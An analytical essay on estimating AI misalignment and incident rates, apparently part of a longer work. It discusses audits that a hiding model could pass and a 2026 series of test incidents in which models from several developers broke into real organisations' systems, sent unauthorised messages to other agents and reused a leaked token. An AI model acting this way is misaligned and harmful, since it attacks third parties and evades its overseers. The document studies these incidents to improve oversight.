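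Holden Karnofsky, who later co-wrote Anthropic's pilot report, argued for a different safeguard in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking follows one chain of reasoning, so a single extreme number can determine the conclusion. Cluster thinking considers a question from several angles and limits the weight of each according to how likely it is to be wrong. Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for making decisions and thought sequence thinking was more useful for generating ideas.

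If there is a 5 percent chance that a misaligned model can hide from the audit, at least 5 percent of misaligned models will pass, however good the audit is otherwise. If all sound models pass, the likelihood ratio of a clean result can't go below 1/20, so a clean result can provide at most 13 decibans of evidence against misalignment. An audit that catches a model sabotaging its work can provide far more than 13 decibans of evidence for misalignment, because a model's ability to hide is no reason to doubt what the audit did find.

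Karnofsky's method still requires working out which perspectives are really different, because counting the record, the audit and METR's agreement as three separate perspectives would give their shared assumption three votes.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, objects to the term "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo argues that people had extended it from counting similar cases to many other methods, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds strange. The research in favour of counting similar cases doesn't support all of these methods, but they gain prestige from sharing the name. Kokotajlo suggests dropping the term and saying which method one means.

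Anthropic's argument is a mixture by this standard. The absence of warning signs in earlier models is a count of similar cases. The expectation that the next model will differ only a little from the last extrapolates a trend, which Mythos Preview broke. The claim that similar training produces similar goals is a causal theory, which Kahneman and Lovallo would have called an inside view. Each part can be wrong even if the others are right, so it would be clearer to assess them separately.

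Even a plain count depends on which cases it includes and what counts as a failure. Suppose the ten earlier models include Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, all of which entered real organisations' systems during tests (Opus 4.6 in an early version). The table applies the uniform prior to different groups of models and assumes somebody would notice every failure. After k failures among n models, the expected failure rate is (k + 1) / (n + 2).

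| Comparison group | What counts as a failure | Failures | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten earlier models | A coherent harmful goal | 0 of 10 | 8.3% |
| Ten earlier models | Entering a real system during a test | 3 of 10 | 33% |
| Models after an unusually large jump | A coherent harmful goal | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| Models after an unusually large jump | More risk than the developer knew of at first internal use | 1 of 1 | 67% |

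Each row describes Anthropic's record fairly, but the results differ by a factor of eight. The broad group has more cases, but they have less in common with the new model. The group of models after a large jump is a closer match but contains only Mythos Preview.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It has no general solution, but the decision at hand can narrow the choice. Someone deciding whether to give a model an open internet connection during a hacking exercise should count break-ins. If the worry is that a model will secretly sabotage safety research, the relevant count is of harmful goals, although the detection rate for those is much less certain.

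Anthropic's August claim refers to unknown misalignment, but misalignment stops being unknown as soon as anyone finds it. A count of unknown problems in earlier models would therefore always be zero. It is more useful to count the models in which serious misalignment was found after the developer had finished its assessment. Mythos 5 is one of them, since Anthropic's audit before release had given no warning of anything so severe.

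A developer can settle such questions before it trains the next model by writing down which earlier models it will use for comparison and which later discoveries will count against them. These criteria would fit in the April report's existing section on observations that could change Anthropic's assessment.

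## Incidents at other companies as evidence about one's own models

A developer with only ten models of its own can enlarge the comparison group by adding other companies' models. In the summer of 2026 the public learned that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Before counting these as four independent warnings about frontier models in general, an overseer needs to know how each case came to light, because one company's disclosure can prompt others to look for similar cases, and one mistake can produce several disclosures.

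### Why each organisation looked

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the investigation started with an internal security alert on 19 July about unusual use of credentials. The next day, staff connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face's announcement didn't start the investigation, though it probably helped OpenAI understand what it had found.

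OpenAI could have investigated earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal server. The people who handled that outage didn't know about the messages, so they rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI has since written clearer rules for passing on such warnings. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so an alert of that kind starts as a trigger and becomes a veto if nobody clears it in time.

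OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Staff looked for the same problem, a model reaching the internet from a test that should have been sealed, and by the next day they had found three incidents. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

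The AI Security Institute (AISI) found its incident without such a prompt. Its *Incident Report* describes an alert on 28 July, when security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Unlike the other testers, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access.

On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed two more incidents, this time after hearing about them from its testers (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's first disclosure had prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic told Irregular, a startup that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers, about its findings on 27 July. Irregular alerted OpenAI on 29 July, and AISI did so on 3 August. OpenAI's first disclosure therefore seems to have led, within eight days, to news about OpenAI's own models.

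Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). On 18 September, Google confirmed three incidents from May that *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin, for *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), that the startup had notified all the relevant labs in late July. In their statements to the press, Meta and Google didn't explain what started any search of their own, so Irregular's notice is the most likely prompt.

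| Who disclosed | Date | What prompted the search | Part played by another organisation's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | 21 July | Its own security alert | Probably helped to identify the victim |
| Anthropic | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure | Direct |
| AISI | 4 August | Its own security alert | None mentioned |
| OpenAI, outside tests | 4 August | Notices from Irregular and AISI | Probably indirect, in the Irregular case |
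| Meta | 5 August | Not stated | Probably indirect |
| Google | 18 September | Not stated | Probably indirect |

### One supplier, one mistake

Four of the six disclosures involve Irregular's tests. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains that its engineers invented a company name for a hacking exercise without noticing that it matched a real domain. The exercise was connected to the internet by mistake, and several customers' models attacked the real site. Irregular writes that the later disclosures by its customers concern the same issue and "are not materially separate incidents".

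Irregular has an interest in saying it made one mistake rather than several, but other accounts support its explanation. The cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all include a fictional target that shared its name with a real one. However, Irregular traces the issue to a single exercise, while Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different exercises, all with an open connection. Anthropic later found that its fourth incident came from the same supplier. The open connection evidently affected more exercises than the shared name did.

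Treating these disclosures as separate observations can badly distort an estimate. A developer that doesn't use Irregular might start with a 5 percent estimate that its own sealed tests have an open connection, and judge that a leak at another company is three times as likely if such faults are common in the industry. If it counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google as four independent leaks, it multiplies the odds by 81 and its estimate rises to 81 percent, compared with 14 percent if it counts them as one.

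For one of Irregular's customers, a single disclosure was far stronger evidence than that, because it concerned the systems the customer was using. The sensible response was to ask Irregular or inspect the connection, which required no calculation.

The disclosures do give separate evidence of how the models reacted once they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, while Google's Gemini stopped once it realised that its targets were real, according to Sabin. Still, every model encountered the same misleading name, which encouraged the same mistake, so even these observations aren't fully independent. Irregular adds that the real site was poorly protected and easy for most frontier models to exploit. A successful break-in is therefore weak evidence of any one model's hacking ability.

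### What carries over to another company's model

AISI's tests come closest to a controlled comparison, because seven models from different developers faced the same two simulated networks. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5, giving it the 21 percent rate mentioned earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such action in one of its 35 runs, or 3 percent, and the other five models in none of their 44. An overseer who had applied the Mythos 5 rate to GPT-5.6 Sol would have overestimated that model's rate about sevenfold.

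Even these runs influenced one another. Another lab's agent had left an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in public, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused it in its single bad run. Part of that run couldn't have happened otherwise. AISI also catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions but warned that they weren't separate incidents, since most came from one sustained effort by Mythos 5. The same events can thus count as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions.

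The conditions that lead to an incident carry over better than its rate. One such condition is a task that the model can't complete. OpenAI's models were working on a hacking benchmark of 898 tasks, and before the incident none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

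(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault. Anthropic's internal research model began scanning the internet when it couldn't reach its assigned target. These cases come from different organisations and test environments, so they support each other more than the four Irregular disclosures do. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that every exercise can be solved before they run it.

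Shared training methods are a weaker reason to apply one company's incidents to another's models, because developers publish little about them. OpenAI thinks its agents' unauthorised messages came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents used them, but Anthropic found no coordination in its own four incidents. A developer that trains agents to cooperate therefore has good reason to look for such messages, but it can't infer how often it will find them.

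The best way for a developer to learn from another company's incident is to recreate it with its own models, because the results, despite the limits of simulations, are then about those models. Anthropic built simulations that drew on the OpenAI and AISI incidents and ran its own models in them. It also trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. That model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. In Anthropic's later simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 percent of the time, far less often than Mythos 5 had.

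### Counting incidents from the news

Public databases collect incidents from the whole industry, so it is tempting to use them to estimate a base rate. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts reports from anyone. Most reports are news articles, and editors group reports about the same event under one numbered incident. The database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page, named after Meta's model, lists the Meta case as incident 1649, with three reports. The numbers run in order, so the database had collected roughly 1,650 incidents by early August 2026.

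The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to gather news articles and an AI system to write and classify the entries. This is faster than human editing but produces more duplicates. On 6 August the monitor logged the Meta case twice. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage and classifies the harm as reputational. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports changes to the victim's systems and classifies the harm as economic. The same break-in therefore counts as one incident in the first database, two in the OECD's, and three if each article is counted.

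The dates of database entries can also mislead. The AI Incident Database dates the Meta case 5 August, when Meta announced it, although Irregular had notified the labs in July. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September but covers incidents from between April and July. Anthropic had disclosed them on 30 July, and the entry appeared a day after the company published a further post about its response. The earliest known case dates from January, but a chart of entries by month would show a burst of break-ins in late summer, largely because of a burst of searching for such cases.

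Changes in news coverage can produce a trend by themselves. If 100 failures happen every month and journalists report 10 percent of them, a database built from their reports gains 10 entries a month. If a famous case then leads journalists to report 25 percent, the database gains 25 a month, even though the models haven't changed. Journalists also give more coverage to well-known companies, so a developer's incident count partly reflects how well known it is.

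The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* logs Anthropic's August 2026 risk report as an "AI Hazard" because the model it describes could plausibly lead to harm. This follows the monitor's definition of a hazard, but the event it logs is the publication of a risk assessment. A developer that assessed the same risk and did not publish the result would have no entry. The report also discusses security incidents that the monitor had already logged, so this entry counts the same break-ins again. An overseer who used these counts to compare developers would penalise the ones that publish most.

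### The missing number of uses

Even a perfect list of incidents wouldn't give an incident rate, because the databases don't record how often people used the systems without trouble. If reported incidents double in a year while use triples, the rate of reported incidents per use falls by a third.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 200 | 400 |
| Uses | 1 billion | 3 billion |
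| Reported incidents per million uses | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Share of incidents that get reported | 10% | 5% |
| Actual incidents per million uses | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The number of reports doubles, but the reported rate falls by a third. The last two rows assume that the share of incidents reported also drops from 10 to 5 percent, in which case the actual rate rises by a third. Someone who knows the number of uses but not the share reported can therefore mistake a rising rate for a falling one. The number of victims grows whether the rate rises or falls.

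The models' uses also have to be comparable. Anthropic's July review found incidents in about one in 23,500 runs. Irregular puts its rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and AISI's figure is one in 12 runs. Much of the gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. All of AISI's agents had internet access and a very hard task, while most of the other runs offered little chance of such an incident. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had the opportunity to do that kind of harm.

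### Reporting duties in aviation, medicine and AI

Aviation investigators in the United States can calculate accidents per 100,000 flight hours because aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident, and airlines separately report their flights and flying hours to the government. NASA also runs a voluntary system in which pilots report near misses in confidence. NASA warns users not to infer from these reports how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of pilots report.

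Compulsory reporting isn't enough to establish how often a harm occurs. Medical device manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, but the agency cautions that its database can't establish rates, partly because it lacks figures on how often people use each device. Hospitals can calculate a rate for infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in a large vein, because staff count how many patients have one each day. They report infections per 1,000 line-days, which measure exposure to the risk better than a count of all patients would.

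Some laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

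An overseer still couldn't work out a usable incident rate from what these laws would provide. Much of California's definition depends on death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, so many of the summer's break-ins probably fall outside it. Neither state law requires companies to report the number of uses alongside the incidents. California's reports are also confidential, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

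In an August letter about the Meta incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose. A duty to disclose would have mattered most in Google's case. If Irregular did notify Google in late July, the public learned of the break-ins about seven weeks later, from a newspaper. Anthropic and AISI each published within about a week of finding theirs. A law that also required developers to count their high-risk test runs would give them little extra work, since Anthropic, Irregular and AISI have already produced such counts.

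### Where to search and how often to audit

Other companies' incidents are already useful for deciding where to search. OpenAI's disclosure was weak evidence about whether Claude had broken into anything, but it helped Anthropic choose which transcripts to read, and reading them took about a day. The summer's cases suggest checking tests run by outside suppliers, exercises whose fictional names match real domains, and tasks that no model has ever solved. Duplicates and missing denominators matter little here, because one well-described incident is enough to justify a check. However, a search modelled on another company's incident will mostly find similar incidents.

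Rough rates can also help to decide how often to audit. Let an audit cost C, let incidents occur λ times a week, and let each one cost h for every week that it goes unnoticed. If every audit finds everything and they are T weeks apart, an incident waits T/2 weeks on average, and the total weekly cost is

C/T + λhT/2.

This is lowest when

T = √(2C / (λh)).

A developer that does 10,000 high-risk test runs a week should expect about 0.43 bad runs a week if its rate matches Anthropic's, which is one in 23,500. If the burden of an audit equals the harm of leaving one bad run unnoticed for a week, the best interval between audits is about 15 days.

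Because the best audit interval depends on the square root of the rate, an error in the rate has a limited effect on this decision. If the true rate is three times as high, the best interval is about nine days, but keeping to 15 costs a developer only 15 percent more than necessary. Errors matter much more in a release decision, because a threefold error in a small starting probability produces nearly a threefold error in the final one, which can easily move it across the threshold. The audit calculation still needs a rate from comparable runs. A developer should take it from its own reviews, or from a tester that publishes both its incidents and its runs, because the total in a news-based database isn't enough to calculate one.
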